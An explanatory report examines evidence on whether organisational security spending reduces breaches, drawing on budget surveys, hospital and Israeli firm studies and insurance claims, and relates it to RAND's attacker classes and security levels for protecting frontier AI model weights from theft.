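# Does security spending predict breaches in large organisations, and what would protecting AI model weights cost?

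## What counts as security spending, a breach and a state attacker

Security spending is the money an organisation puts into preventing, detecting and responding to attacks on its computer systems, including the cost of staff, tools and facilities. Large organisations, including frontier labs, typically set the amount once a year. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they hold model weights that a foreign government might want badly enough to steal. There is no standard price for preventing such a theft, so a lab can only look at what spending has achieved at other organisations, most of which faced different attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, names several US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the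 victims of severe breaches that had invested heavily in security. These examples leave out the attacks that the same spending stopped, so they cannot settle whether spending works.

Whether a security budget is large enough depends on whose losses it should cover. Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND report, argued in an essay for the think tank IFP that market forces will produce too little security at AI companies. A company bears only a fraction of the harm from a breach of its systems, and it puts itself at a disadvantage if it invests heavily while its competitors do not. If Nevo is right, the budget that best serves a lab's shareholders is smaller than the one that best serves everybody else, so anyone judging the budget has to choose between those standards before looking at the numbers.

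### What a security budget contains

The most detailed public figures come from surveys of the executives in charge of security. For its *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025), the research and advisory firm IANS surveyed 587 of them about their own budgets. Staff took 39% of the average budget, software 29% and outsourcing 12%; the remaining fifth went on projects, hardware, training and discretionary items. Tools for day-to-day security operations were the largest of ten categories of software spending, at 16%. By 2026 software had risen to 35% of the budget, two percentage points below staff. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the rise to new spending on AI.

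These categories do not identify controls, which are specific protective measures such as two-factor login or network segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others). A company that spends $5 million on software may get one well-run control or a dozen products that nobody has time to configure. The second outcome is plausible, since only 11% of the executives in the 2025 survey thought their teams had enough staff.

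Security budgets also leave out the research time that labs lose to security measures. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that measures strong enough to stop sophisticated attackers often limit collaboration and slow development.

### How firms report what they spend

The simplest measure of security spending is the total amount spent. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) summarises a 2026 IANS survey in which annual budgets ran from about $1 million at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at companies with revenue above $10 billion. The market research firm Gartner (2025) forecast worldwide spending of $213 billion in 2025. Gartner later forecast $244 billion for 2026 in *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025).

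Analysts compare firms of different sizes by measuring security spending as a share of IT budget or revenue. In 2025, security took 10.9% of the average IT budget and 0.69% of average revenue, according to IANS. The share of IT spending had risen from 8.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024. It fell in 2025 even though the average security budget grew by 4%, because spending on AI and cloud infrastructure pushed up total IT spending faster. The ratio's dependence on total IT spending is an extreme problem at a frontier lab, since computing is most of what the company buys. For such a lab, 10.9% of the IT budget could be a huge sum or a modest one, depending on whether the accountants count the training chips as IT.

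Ratios also vary by sector and can be inconsistent even within one survey. RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark 2026*, a survey of 201 security chiefs by an association of retail and hospitality companies, put security at 0.75% of revenue and 5.8% of IT spending, and IT spending at 3.9% of revenue, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*. Multiplying the last two figures puts security at 0.23% of revenue, less than a third of the stated 0.75%. Averages across firms need not multiply exactly, and a few heavy spenders can raise one of them, but a gap that wide is a reason not to apply any single ratio to another company. Company size matters as well. A security budget of $30 million is 0.3% of $10 billion in revenue, whereas the 0.69% average would give the same company $69 million.

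Jones reported that security spending rose 5% in the 2026 survey, while Muncaster reported that median growth in the same survey was flat. Both can be true because 55% of respondents held their budgets level or cut them, and increases at the others lifted the average. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026), which draws on 355 security chiefs, reports that budgets at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue grew 5% in 2025, down from 8% the year before.

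Companies often raise their security budgets for reasons that have little to do with attackers. Muncaster reports that IANS found ownership and financial performance mattered most, with 71% of venture-backed companies raising their security budgets in 2026, compared with 52% of listed ones. In other cases, companies spend more because they have had a breach, which is one reason why simple comparisons of spending and breaches are misleading.

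Security can also be measured without using money, by counting staff or controls. Headcount is easy to compare, but it misses whatever a firm outsources. A count of controls better reflects the obstacles an attacker faces, but it gives every control the same weight. For example, it would count multifactor authentication and automatic screen locks equally, both of which are on RAND's list for its lowest level of protection.

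All the survey figures are self-reported by people with an interest in larger budgets. IANS recommends its benchmarks to security chiefs for requesting more resources. A security chief who wins an increase by pointing to the average then reports the new figure in the next survey. The benchmarks are good evidence of common practice, but they don't measure how many breaches the money prevented.

### How outcomes enter the record

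An incident is a malicious event that an organisation had to handle, whether or not the attacker got in. A breach is an incident in which the attacker gained unauthorised access to systems or data. If someone tries stolen passwords on a company's login page, the attempt is an incident even if the security team blocks it, and it is also a breach if one of the passwords works. Researchers can use five kinds of record to study what security spending achieves, and each kind leaves something out.

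Disclosed breaches are the easiest to count. Companies announce them because a law requires it or because the thief has already published the data. Many notification laws apply only to the loss of personal information, so they may not cover a copied model file that contains no customer records. Counts of incidents handled include far more events, and come from an organisation's own logs or from surveys of the people who keep them. But a company that buys better monitoring will find attacks it used to miss, so good spending can raise the count.

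Insurance claims are useful because an outside party has checked and priced the loss. But a claim exists only if the victim had a policy, noticed the damage and had a covered cost worth claiming. Ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, creates such costs immediately, while a spy who copies a file without disrupting anything may create none.

Audit scores and test results can be collected without a real attack. An auditor checks whether the controls on a list exist and work, so the score measures protection rather than breaches. A test by a red team, a group hired or assigned to attack an organisation's systems, is closer to a real breach. However, its results depend on the team's skill, and IFP published Nevo's warning that commercial testers cannot replicate the advanced techniques of state-sponsored operations. A lab that holds off a commercial red team therefore has some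 evidence that it can resist criminals, but less evidence that it can resist foreign intelligence services.

The gap is widest for state-level intrusions, which are breaches carried out by or for a government. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. So the lack of publicly reported breaches at a frontier lab is weak evidence that nobody has got in, and any study based on disclosed breaches will undercount state attacks.

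### Model weights and why a theft is permanent

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well. Almost everything the developer paid for, namely the data, the computing time and the improvements in method, ends up in the weights. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

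Someone who copies the weights skips all of that. According to RAND's analysis, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and a transfer of that size is easier to notice or block than the theft of a design idea, which an engineer can memorise.

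A developer cannot recall, update or switch off a stolen copy of its model's weights, because the copy works without any contact with the developer. After most other thefts the victim can repair part of the damage, as when a bank cancels stolen cards or a company resets stolen passwords. The developer's restrictions on use and monitoring for misuse run on its own servers, so they don't cover the stolen copy. If the thief publishes the file, guarding the remaining copies becomes pointless. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time, referring to models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. A stolen model does lose value as newer ones overtake it.

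A lab should judge its security spending by the chance that no theft occurs while the model still matters, because later spending can't reverse a theft. A retailer can reasonably judge its budget by the number of breaches per year, and a fall from four to one is a good result. If a lab has a 95% chance of avoiding theft in any one year and the years are independent, its chance of avoiding theft for three years is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. That leaves a 14% chance of an irreversible loss.

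### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Discussions of how well a lab should protect its weights mostly use a scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a later attempt to set out requirements for SL5, traces the term to that report. The table follows the original definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted in 2026.

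| Class | Comparable to | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional skill, for several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
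| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
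| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

Each class describes an operation rather than the organisation behind it, so the same hacker group falls under OC2 when it attacks at random and under OC3 when it puts ten people on one company for months. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only their handful of highest-priority operations. A lab that fears a particular government therefore still has to estimate how much that government wants its model.

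The budgets look low because they leave out what a state has already spent on tools and access to networks. OC4's $10 million, spread over 100 people for a year, is $100,000 each, hardly more than a salary. RAND warns that one more attack costs much less than building the capability from nothing. As examples of what states spend on that capability, it cites at least $3.7 billion that the US Department of Defense allocated to cyber operations in 2020, and an alleged $400 million to $800 million a year for North Korea. For a company with a yearly security budget of $30 million, one OC4 operation costs a third of that budget, and one OC5 operation can cost more than thirty times as much as the budget.

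Each level includes the controls of the levels below it. SL1 consists of modern platforms, sensible settings and ordinary commercial security products. SL2 applies industry best practice everywhere. From SL3 up, the defender has to assume that the attacker is an employee or already has a way in, so few people may access the weights and a second, independent layer of security must back up the first. SL4 isolates the systems that store the weights and enforces limits in hardware. SL5 puts security ahead of convenience and availability, and according to IFP, no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the same levels WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a parallel scale for research ideas.

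RAND is more cautious about the higher security levels. It says an SL3 system "can likely" stop its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. This caution fits the method, because the levels rest on careful professional judgement and RAND attached no measured failure rate to any of them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways of attacking, and asked how feasible each was for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5. It then placed a control against a given attack in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the levels are least certain at the top, where a lab worried about states would need them.

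### Opportunists and attackers who want one victim

The value of security spending depends more on whether an attacker is opportunistic or targeted than on the size of the attacker's budget. An opportunistic attacker looks for any weak victim. The definition of OC1 includes experienced hackers who "spray and pray", trying the same technique on everybody to see where it works. Such an attacker may scan the internet for machines that lack a certain software update, break into those and ignore the rest. A targeted attacker chooses the victim first. If the update is in place, this attacker tries a forged email, then a supplier with access to the network, then perhaps a bribe. RAND describes top-end state operations as the work of dedicated teams that tailor their research to each target.

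A firm only needs to be harder to attack than other firms to deter an opportunistic attacker. Cheap, standard controls can achieve that, and the benefit should show up quickly in breach counts. But some of the deterred attackers may breach other firms instead, so a study that compares well-defended firms with badly defended ones may overstate how much security reduces the total number of breaches.

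Displacement does not protect a lab from an attacker that wants its weights, because the attacker cannot get the same file from another company. Every route to the weights has to cost the attacker more than the weights are worth to it, and one neglected route is enough to lose them. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd on persistent attackers: "the attack surface is the vulnerability". He means that anything such an attacker can reach will eventually turn out to contain a flaw, so the defender gains more by removing ways in than by fixing flaws one at a time. A company can spend heavily on fixes and do better than its peers in every breach survey, yet still be open to an attacker that has singled it out.

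## Estimating the effect of spending from breach studies

Academic studies of firms, hospitals and universities don't directly measure how much each extra million dollars of security spending lowers the yearly chance of a breach, because researchers can rarely see security budgets. Most studies instead count an organisation's security products or controls and compare that count with the breaches it reports. The simplest comparisons often suggest that security does harm, because organisations with more of it report more breaches. There are good reasons to distrust that result, and a few studies have found ways to avoid it.

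### Why raw comparisons mislead

One reason is reverse causation, in which breaches, or the fear of them, lead organisations to spend more on security. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this. It matched each of 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with one of similar size in the same industry that had not reported an attack. In 2018, before the attacks, the attacked group had an average of 2.43 security products and the other group had 2.46. By 2022 the averages were 6.51 and 5.11. A researcher who had only the 2022 figures would find that attacked organisations own more security products, and might conclude that the products are useless.

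The gap in total products could be due to chance, but the attacked organisations also bought more kinds of product, and that difference is less likely to be. If owning more products protected organisations, the attacked group should have started with fewer in 2018, and it did not. This evidence is weaker, though, because with only 102 pairs the study could easily have missed a difference of half a product, a fifth of the average.

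Company accounts show the same sequence. Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, matched 338 incidents at US listed companies with similar companies that had none, and tracked both groups' quarterly filings from a year before the incident to a year after. Operating and capital spending rose after an attack and stayed higher, and the companies took on more liabilities to pay for it. The extra investment followed data breaches, whereas ransomware mostly reduced its victims' earnings. The spending figures are company-wide totals, so they don't show how much went to security.

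Other studies from the same few years also found that organisations spent more after a breach. Hajizada and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bana and others in which companies hired more IT and security staff after a breach. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes research by Jensen and Paine on American-style municipal bonds, in which municipalities' IT spending rose over the 24 months after a ransomware attack. Their bond yields fell over the same period, and Jensen and Paine argue that the spending had lowered the risk of another attack. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring the effect of spending on risk, but it measures what bond investors believed. The others measure how breaches affect budgets, but someone setting a budget needs to know how much spending reduces risk.

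Raw comparisons also mislead because attractive targets spend more on security. Suppose that 500 firms are attractive to attackers and 500 are not. Of the attractive firms, 80% have a certain control, which cuts their yearly breach risk from 40% to 20%. Only 20% of the unattractive firms have it, and it cuts their risk from 4% to 2%.

| Firms | Number | Breach risk | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
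| Attractive, with the control | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| Attractive, without it | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Unattractive, with the control | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Unattractive, without it | 400 | 4% | 16 |

The 500 firms with the control have 82 breaches, a rate of 16.4%, and the 500 firms without it have 56, a rate of 11.2%. The control halves the risk of every firm that has it, but it appears to increase risk in a pooled comparison because most of the firms that have it are attractive targets. There would be 110 breaches if all 1,000 firms had the control and 220 if none did.

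The solution is to compare firms that are attractive to attackers only with other such firms, but researchers have to know which firms those are. Size and industry are easy to observe, but the value of what a firm keeps on its servers is much harder to measure, and at a frontier lab that value is the most important factor. A lab with a few hundred employees may look like any other software company in a survey but be a far more valuable target.

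Better detection distorts the count in the same direction. Suppose a new monitoring system cuts a company's actual breaches from ten a year to six, and raises the share the company notices from 30% to 70%. Its recorded breaches rise from three a year to about four. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that organisations discover only one breach in ten, so this kind of error could be large.

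Companies also don't disclose every breach they notice. US listed companies have to report material incidents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Mutallimov and colleagues describe the reporting as incomplete and inconsistent. The direction of the resulting bias depends on which companies fail to disclose. If large, closely regulated firms both spend more and disclose more, security spending looks less effective than it is. If the firms with the best security teams also have the best lawyers, who help them avoid disclosure, spending may look more effective than it is.

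Finally, some organisations adopt controls for show. Angst and colleagues compare them to a house with an alarm sticker in the window and no alarm. A hospital might install an encryption product to satisfy a regulator and never connect it to the systems that hold patient records. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, found a hint of this in data from 243 hospitals, where compliance with the rules had no effect on actual security among those with mature security operations. A survey that counts controls treats the unconnected product as a working one, which pulls the apparent effect of a control towards zero. The diluted figure may still be a fair guide to what the average buyer gets from a security budget, since that budget includes money spent on unused products.

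### Two readings of the same hospitals

Researchers have studied these questions mainly in American hospitals, because the law makes hospitals disclose breaches and an industry database lists the technology they use. Angst and colleagues followed between 3,998 and 5,882 hospitals a year from 2005 to 2013, and counted 938 breaches. They measured investment by how many of ten kinds of security system each hospital used, ranging from antivirus software to iris scanners. Contrary to their expectation, each additional system was associated with roughly 40% higher odds of a breach at the start of the period, and the association grew slightly stronger over time.

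Their explanation was that some hospitals adopt technology symbolically, to look respectable, while others adopt it substantively and build it into their daily work. No database records which hospitals do which, so they used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over the nine years. In one group the risk climbed steeply, and in the other it levelled off after 2006. Hospitals in the first group tended to be older, smaller, for-profit, religious and slow to adopt new technology, which is roughly what theories of symbolic adoption predict. Teaching hospitals were an exception, because they fell in the second group although the theory predicted they would be symbolic adopters. By 2013 the model's estimate of yearly breach risk was 38 percentage points higher for the symbolic group.

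This supports the idea less than it appears to. Nobody observed whether any hospital used its systems properly. The "symbolic" hospitals are by construction the ones whose breaches increased, so their worse record is not evidence that symbolic adoption is harmful. The group must also have been small. Only 121 hospitals reported a breach in 2013, so at most about 320 of the 5,882 hospitals could have had a risk at least 38 percentage points above the others'. And if the published coefficients are added up to 2013, an extra security system was associated with higher odds of a breach in both groups. In Roddel (2018), *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*, Angst concluded from the work that training and new procedures have to accompany the technology. That is sensible advice, but the hospital data cannot prove it.

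The measurements are also a problem. Angst and colleagues averaged each hospital's systems over all the available years, so the average includes systems bought after a breach. They checked for reverse causation by using, for example, the systems of 2005 to predict the breaches of 2006, and the results hardly changed. This check does not account for how attractive a hospital is to attackers, because an obvious target in 2005 is usually still one in 2006.

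Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, had already studied many of the same hospitals and reached a more encouraging conclusion. Their sample covered 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* Kwon and Johnson separated proactive investments, made before a hospital has had a breach, from reactive ones, made afterwards. They used a hazard model, a method medical researchers use to study survival times, to estimate how investment changes the rate of breaches.

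Proactive investment was associated with a lower breach rate, while reactive investment made no detectable difference. When the analysis used dollar values, each unit of proactive investment was associated with a 4% lower breach rate. Kwon and Johnson estimated those values by multiplying average prices from industry reports, such as $118 per user over three years for a firewall, by the size of the hospital. Two hospitals of the same size with the same controls would therefore have the same figure, even if one had negotiated half price and the other had overpaid. This makes the dollar measure a weighted count of controls, so it is better evidence that proactive investment goes with fewer breaches than of how many fewer.

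In the same analysis, about three-quarters of the benefit of proactive investment disappeared where hospitals were under legal pressure. One plausible explanation is that a hospital acting on its own initiative chooses a control to address a problem it has in mind, while one trying to satisfy a regulator may only need the control for show.

The two teams used the same breach databases but counted different numbers of breached hospitals. For 2005 to 2010, Angst and colleagues counted 515, compared with 234 in the earlier study. They attribute the difference to hospital chains. When a parent company had a breach, they counted all its hospitals as breached, reasoning that most chains share a patient index. The choice is defensible, but it turns one breach at a chain of fifty hospitals into fifty data points.

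Timing is the more important difference. The earlier study separates purchases made before a breach from those made after it, which removes the most obvious form of reverse causation. The later study does not, so its positive correlation is weak evidence that security fails. The earlier study's comparison is also confounded, because hospitals that invest before a breach probably have better managers, who would have had fewer breaches anyway, while hospitals that invest after one have already proved vulnerable. The estimated effect of proactive investment is therefore best read as an upper limit on what the purchases achieved.

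### Who makes the decisions

If management explains part of the difference between hospitals, it should also explain differences between other organisations. Che-Wei Liu, Peng Huang and Henry Lucas studied 504 American universities and colleges over four years. *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020), an account from Maryland Smith, the business school where they did the work, reports that institutions with centralised IT decisions had fewer breaches than those that left them to individual departments. The benefit was larger at universities with many different systems and vendors, and largest at public and research-intensive ones.

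Their explanation is economies of scale. A chemistry department cannot afford a specialist in network intrusions, but a central office that serves forty departments can, and when it finds a weakness in one department it can warn the others. Liu and his colleagues used instrumental variables, a technique explained below, to deal with the timing of breaches and reforms. The result still relies on reported breaches, and a university that centralises its IT may also be improving its management in other ways. Nor does the result include the cost of centralising. It suggests that two institutions with equal budgets can have different breach rates, which is another reason to expect a weak relationship between spending and outcomes. Of the universities in the sample, the research-intensive ones most resemble a frontier lab, where research teams also tend to want control of their own tools.

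Technical expertise among senior leaders may also help prevent breaches at the largest companies. Li, Krause and Withers (2026), in *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, studied Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. Among the larger ones, breaches were less likely if the chief executive had worked in IT or if directors had ties to technology companies, and each effect was stronger when the other factor was present. However, technically minded companies may be more likely both to choose such a chief executive and to have better defences, so the executive may not be the cause of the lower risk.

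*Where is IT in Information Security?* (Li, Leung and Yue, 2020) came closer to studying spending. The version published in 2023 follows 311 US-listed firms over eight years and compares their IT investment with the data breaches they disclosed. It uses a panel vector autoregression, which predicts each year's investment and breaches from the past values of both. The method can therefore separately estimate how investment changes later breaches and how breaches change later investment.

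They found influence in both directions. They also found that security investment alone may not prevent breaches, and that general IT investment worked better when the firm was alert to threats and knew about countermeasures. This may be because replacing an old system can remove a weakness that a security product would only cover up. For example, a company that retires an unsupported database no longer needs a tool to guard it.

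The weak point is how they measured alertness. They used the frequency of security-related terms in a company's regulatory filings, as Gandal, Moore and colleagues point out in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (2023). Lawyers write much of that text, and a company may write more of it because it expects trouble. Such expectations are a problem for the method in general. If a firm learns in March that criminals are targeting its industry, spends more in June and has a breach the next year, the spending precedes the breach in the data but did not cause it.

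### The Israeli survey

Gandal and colleagues addressed cause and effect more directly, and their estimate is the best available for ordinary firms. They used data from a compulsory survey that Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics ran for the National Cyber Directorate between July 2020 and March 2021. The bureau sent it to 2,500 private firms with more than ten employees, and 2,020 replied. The sample excluded agriculture, finance, education and health, which have other regulators.

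In the survey, firms reported which of 20 listed controls they had and whether they had dealt with any cyber attacks in the past 12 months. Of the firms in the analysis, 46% reported an attack. The average firm had 15 of the controls. Gandal and colleagues classed six as basic: a strong password policy, prompt updates, two-factor login, malware detection, software that the manufacturer still supports, and encryption. About 37% of the firms had all six.

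In the raw figures, firms with more security controls were more likely to report an incident. After adjustment for size, industry and internet use, each additional control was still associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident, and having all six basic controls with a 9.5-point higher chance. A firm's attractiveness to attackers clearly plays a part. More than 80% of large, high-revenue firms in risky industries with a strong internet presence had handled an attack, compared with 20% of small firms without a strong internet presence.

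Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable to separate the effect of security controls from the reasons firms have them. An instrumental variable changes spending but affects breaches in no other way. An ideal one would be a lottery in which a government gave controls to firms at random. Neither past breaches nor attractiveness to attackers could then explain which firms received them, so any later difference in breaches would be due to the controls.

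No such lottery existed, so the study used a cybersecurity directive that the Israeli government issued in June 2017. The survey asked firms whether they knew of the directive and whether they had implemented it. The sample is the 993 firms that knew of it. Of these, 384 said they had implemented it fully, and the other 609 had done so partly or not at all. The reported incidents date from 2019 at the earliest, so firms had at least 18 months to act on the directive before any of them occurred.

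The calculation has three steps:

1. Measure how much the instrument changes controls. With other characteristics held equal, firms that implemented the directive had 1.24 more controls than the rest.
2. Measure how much it changes incidents. The published coefficients imply that the same firms were about 5.8 percentage points less likely to have handled one.
3. Divide the second figure by the first. If the extra controls caused the whole difference, each control lowers the chance of an incident by 5.8 ÷ 1.24, or about 4.7 points.

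So a control that seemed to raise the risk by 2.3 points now lowers it by 4.7. The same division works for the six basic controls. Implementing the directive made a firm 15.4 points more likely to have all six, and dividing 5.8 by 0.154 gives a reduction in risk of about 38 points.

Gandal and colleagues illustrate the result with the riskiest firms in the survey, which are large, have high revenue and use cloud services and e-commerce. For such a firm, adopting all six basic controls cuts the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. Having 18 of the 20 controls instead of 13 cuts it from 81% to 58%. In a different statistical model, which keeps probabilities between 0 and 100%, the same five extra controls cut it from 76% to 58%.

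These estimates are imprecise. The p-value is 0.09, so if controls had no effect, chance would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero about one time in eleven. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5 for the six basic controls, and from a fall of 51 points to a rise of 4 for the five additional controls. Gandal and colleagues also report a one-sided test, which considers only whether controls reduce incidents, and that result is significant at the usual 5% level. Controls probably help, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

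### Does the directive work as an instrument?

The estimate depends on the assumption that implementing the directive affects incidents only through the listed controls. The directive is more than 140 pages long, and Gandal and colleagues do not assume that every firm that reported implementing it had followed all of it. They treat the answer as a sign of vigilance, and argue that vigilance reduces incidents because vigilant firms adopt more controls.

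That assumption is hard to accept in full. Vigilant firms presumably also read their alerts, close the accounts of people who have left and notice when an update has failed. A yes-or-no question about each control doesn't capture this. If half of the 5.8-point difference came from these habits, the effect of the six basic controls would drop from 38 points to 19, and the effect of the five additional controls from about 23 points to 12.

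Among firms in the paper's survey with all six basic controls, 47% of those that had implemented the directive handled an incident, compared with 65% of those that had not. Among firms without all six, the rates were almost equal, at 38% and 41%. Gandal and colleagues attribute the first gap to timing, because many of the firms that had the controls but ignored the directive probably bought them after an attack. An equally plausible explanation is that the firms that followed the directive ran the same controls better. The survey did not record when a firm adopted each control, so its data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

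The fall from 80% to 42% likely overstates what a firm would gain by adopting only the six basic controls. Firms that have all six also have more of the other 14. They average 18 controls in total, against 13 for firms that lack at least one of the six. The calculation attributes the whole difference in incidents to the six, including any part due to the other controls.

Other errors would make controls look less effective than they are. Some firms may have implemented the directive because of an incident, which is a milder form of reverse causation. Gandal and colleagues acknowledge this, and use a test for imperfect instruments to argue that the true effect is larger than their estimate. Vigilant firms may also notice attacks that others miss. Still, diligence seems the more serious problem, because the result rests on a difference of 5.8 points between two groups of firms, and a little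 extra care in one group would be enough to produce a good part of it.

The outcome needs as much caution as the instrument, because the survey's definition of handling an attack covers failed attempts as well as successful breaches. The fall from 80% to 42% is therefore a fall in incidents of either kind, and only about a tenth of the firms that handled one reported any harm. A good email filter could reduce the number of attacks that staff have to deal with without changing the number of successful break-ins. Two-factor login could prevent break-ins even if the attempts continue. Hajizada and colleagues, whose team includes three of the four people behind the Israeli study, later described it as robust causal evidence about data breaches, but the survey question doesn't support a claim that strong.

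### From controls to money

The Israeli study counts controls but does not price them, so this rough estimate uses Kwon and Johnson's hospital price list. They put the three-year cost per user at $90 for antivirus software, $24 for encryption and about $108 for user authentication. These roughly correspond to three of the six basic controls and together cost about $74 per user per year at the prices of the time, or about $74,000 a year for a firm with 1,000 employees. The other three (passwords, updates and supported software) mainly require staff time and the occasional replacement of an old system.

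These sums are tiny compared with the budgets of more than $30 million that IANS found at the largest companies. If the Israeli estimate is even half right, the first small part of a security budget greatly reduces risk. The rest may also help, but no study described here measures its effect. A company also can't calculate the value of its whole budget by multiplying the effect per control by the number of controls. At 4.7 points each, 18 controls would remove 85 points of risk, more than the riskiest firms in the survey's example had to begin with. The model fits a straight line, which is an approximation for firms near the average of 15 controls.

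A direct estimate of the effect of spending would need actual security budgets, recorded before the breaches being studied, from firms that are similarly attractive to attackers. South Korea's disclosed budgets come closer to this than anything in the American or Israeli data.

### How large an effect to expect, and against whom

A large company that lacks several standard controls can reasonably plan on cutting its chance of an incident by about a quarter by adding them, which corresponds to the fall from 81% to 58% with five additional controls. The estimate for the basic controls is nearer a half, but it includes the benefit of other controls. Allowing for diligence could lower the estimate of a quarter to about 15%, and the statistics do not rule out zero. The reduction is also likely to be smaller if the company buys the controls to satisfy an auditor, or buys more than its staff can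 run.

A frontier lab probably has most of the 20 controls already. They are ordinary measures of the kind that RAND places at its lower security levels, and the average firm in the Israeli survey had 15 of them. For a lab that has 19, the survey is evidence that adopting them was right, but it is of very little use in estimating the value of spending another $10 million on isolated servers or hardware limits on copying, because almost no firm in any of these samples had such measures.

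The attackers differ as well. None of these studies recorded who was behind each breach. Ransomware gangs carried out the attacks in the American product data. The hospital breaches were losses of patient records, some caused by staff who bypassed security rules for convenience. The Israeli firms reported the attacks they had noticed. Most of this activity belongs in RAND's classes OC1 to OC3, which range from amateurs to organised criminals and insiders. Undetected spying by governments is missing from the data, so every result in these studies could have been the same even if standard controls had no effect on it.

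## Reading insurance claims data

Insurance claims offer another way to link security controls to losses. A company that wants cyber insurance usually finds an insurer through a broker and answers a questionnaire about its controls. The broker can later match the answers with its clients' claims. These records include events that never became public, so they fill some of the gaps in breach databases. But the firms that publish the results usually sell insurance or security services.

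### What a signal strength measures

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023 by the American broker and consultancy Marsh McLennan, matched clients' answers with claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It counted both paid claims and notices of events that caused no insured loss. Across all industries, 9.6% of organisations had an event in that period.

For each question, the analysts calculated a "signal strength". This is the share of organisations answering no that had an event, divided by the same share for those answering yes. If 20% of firms without a control had an event and 10% of firms with it did, the signal strength is 2. A value of 1 means both groups were equally likely to have an event. The table lists seven of the ten highest values, with the equivalent percentage difference added.

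| Control | Signal strength | Likelihood of an event, compared with firms without it | Share of firms that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated hardening | 5.58 | 82% lower | 96% |
| Managed administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 66% lower | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 55% lower | 82% |
| Security operations centre with basic alerts | 2.19 | 54% lower | 88% |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 54% lower | 24% |
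| Target of fixing critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 36% lower | 53% |
| Operations centre with round-the-clock staff and threat intelligence | 1.56 | 36% lower | 85% |

Automated hardening uses software to apply secure settings to a company's machines and restore those settings if they change. Marsh McLennan (2023) said in the press release for the study that organisations with automated hardening were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident.

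That figure depends on the 4% of organisations that lacked hardening. Suppose the study had covered 1,000 organisations (the report gives no total). The published rates imply that about 18 of the 40 without hardening had an event, or 45%, compared with 78 of the 960 with it, or 8%. If the 40 had adopted hardening and their risk had fallen to 8%, the total would have dropped from 96 events to 81. The other 960, which almost certainly include any frontier lab, already had hardening, so they could expect no further reduction from adopting it.

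A company that cannot enforce settings on its own computers probably has other problems too. It may not know which machines it owns, or may have nobody in charge of them. Marsh McLennan tested each control without adjusting for the others, so the hardening figure includes the effects of all these weaknesses. It therefore warns readers not to multiply the figures. Multiplying the top five would imply that a company with all of those controls is about 174 times less likely to have an event than a company with none.

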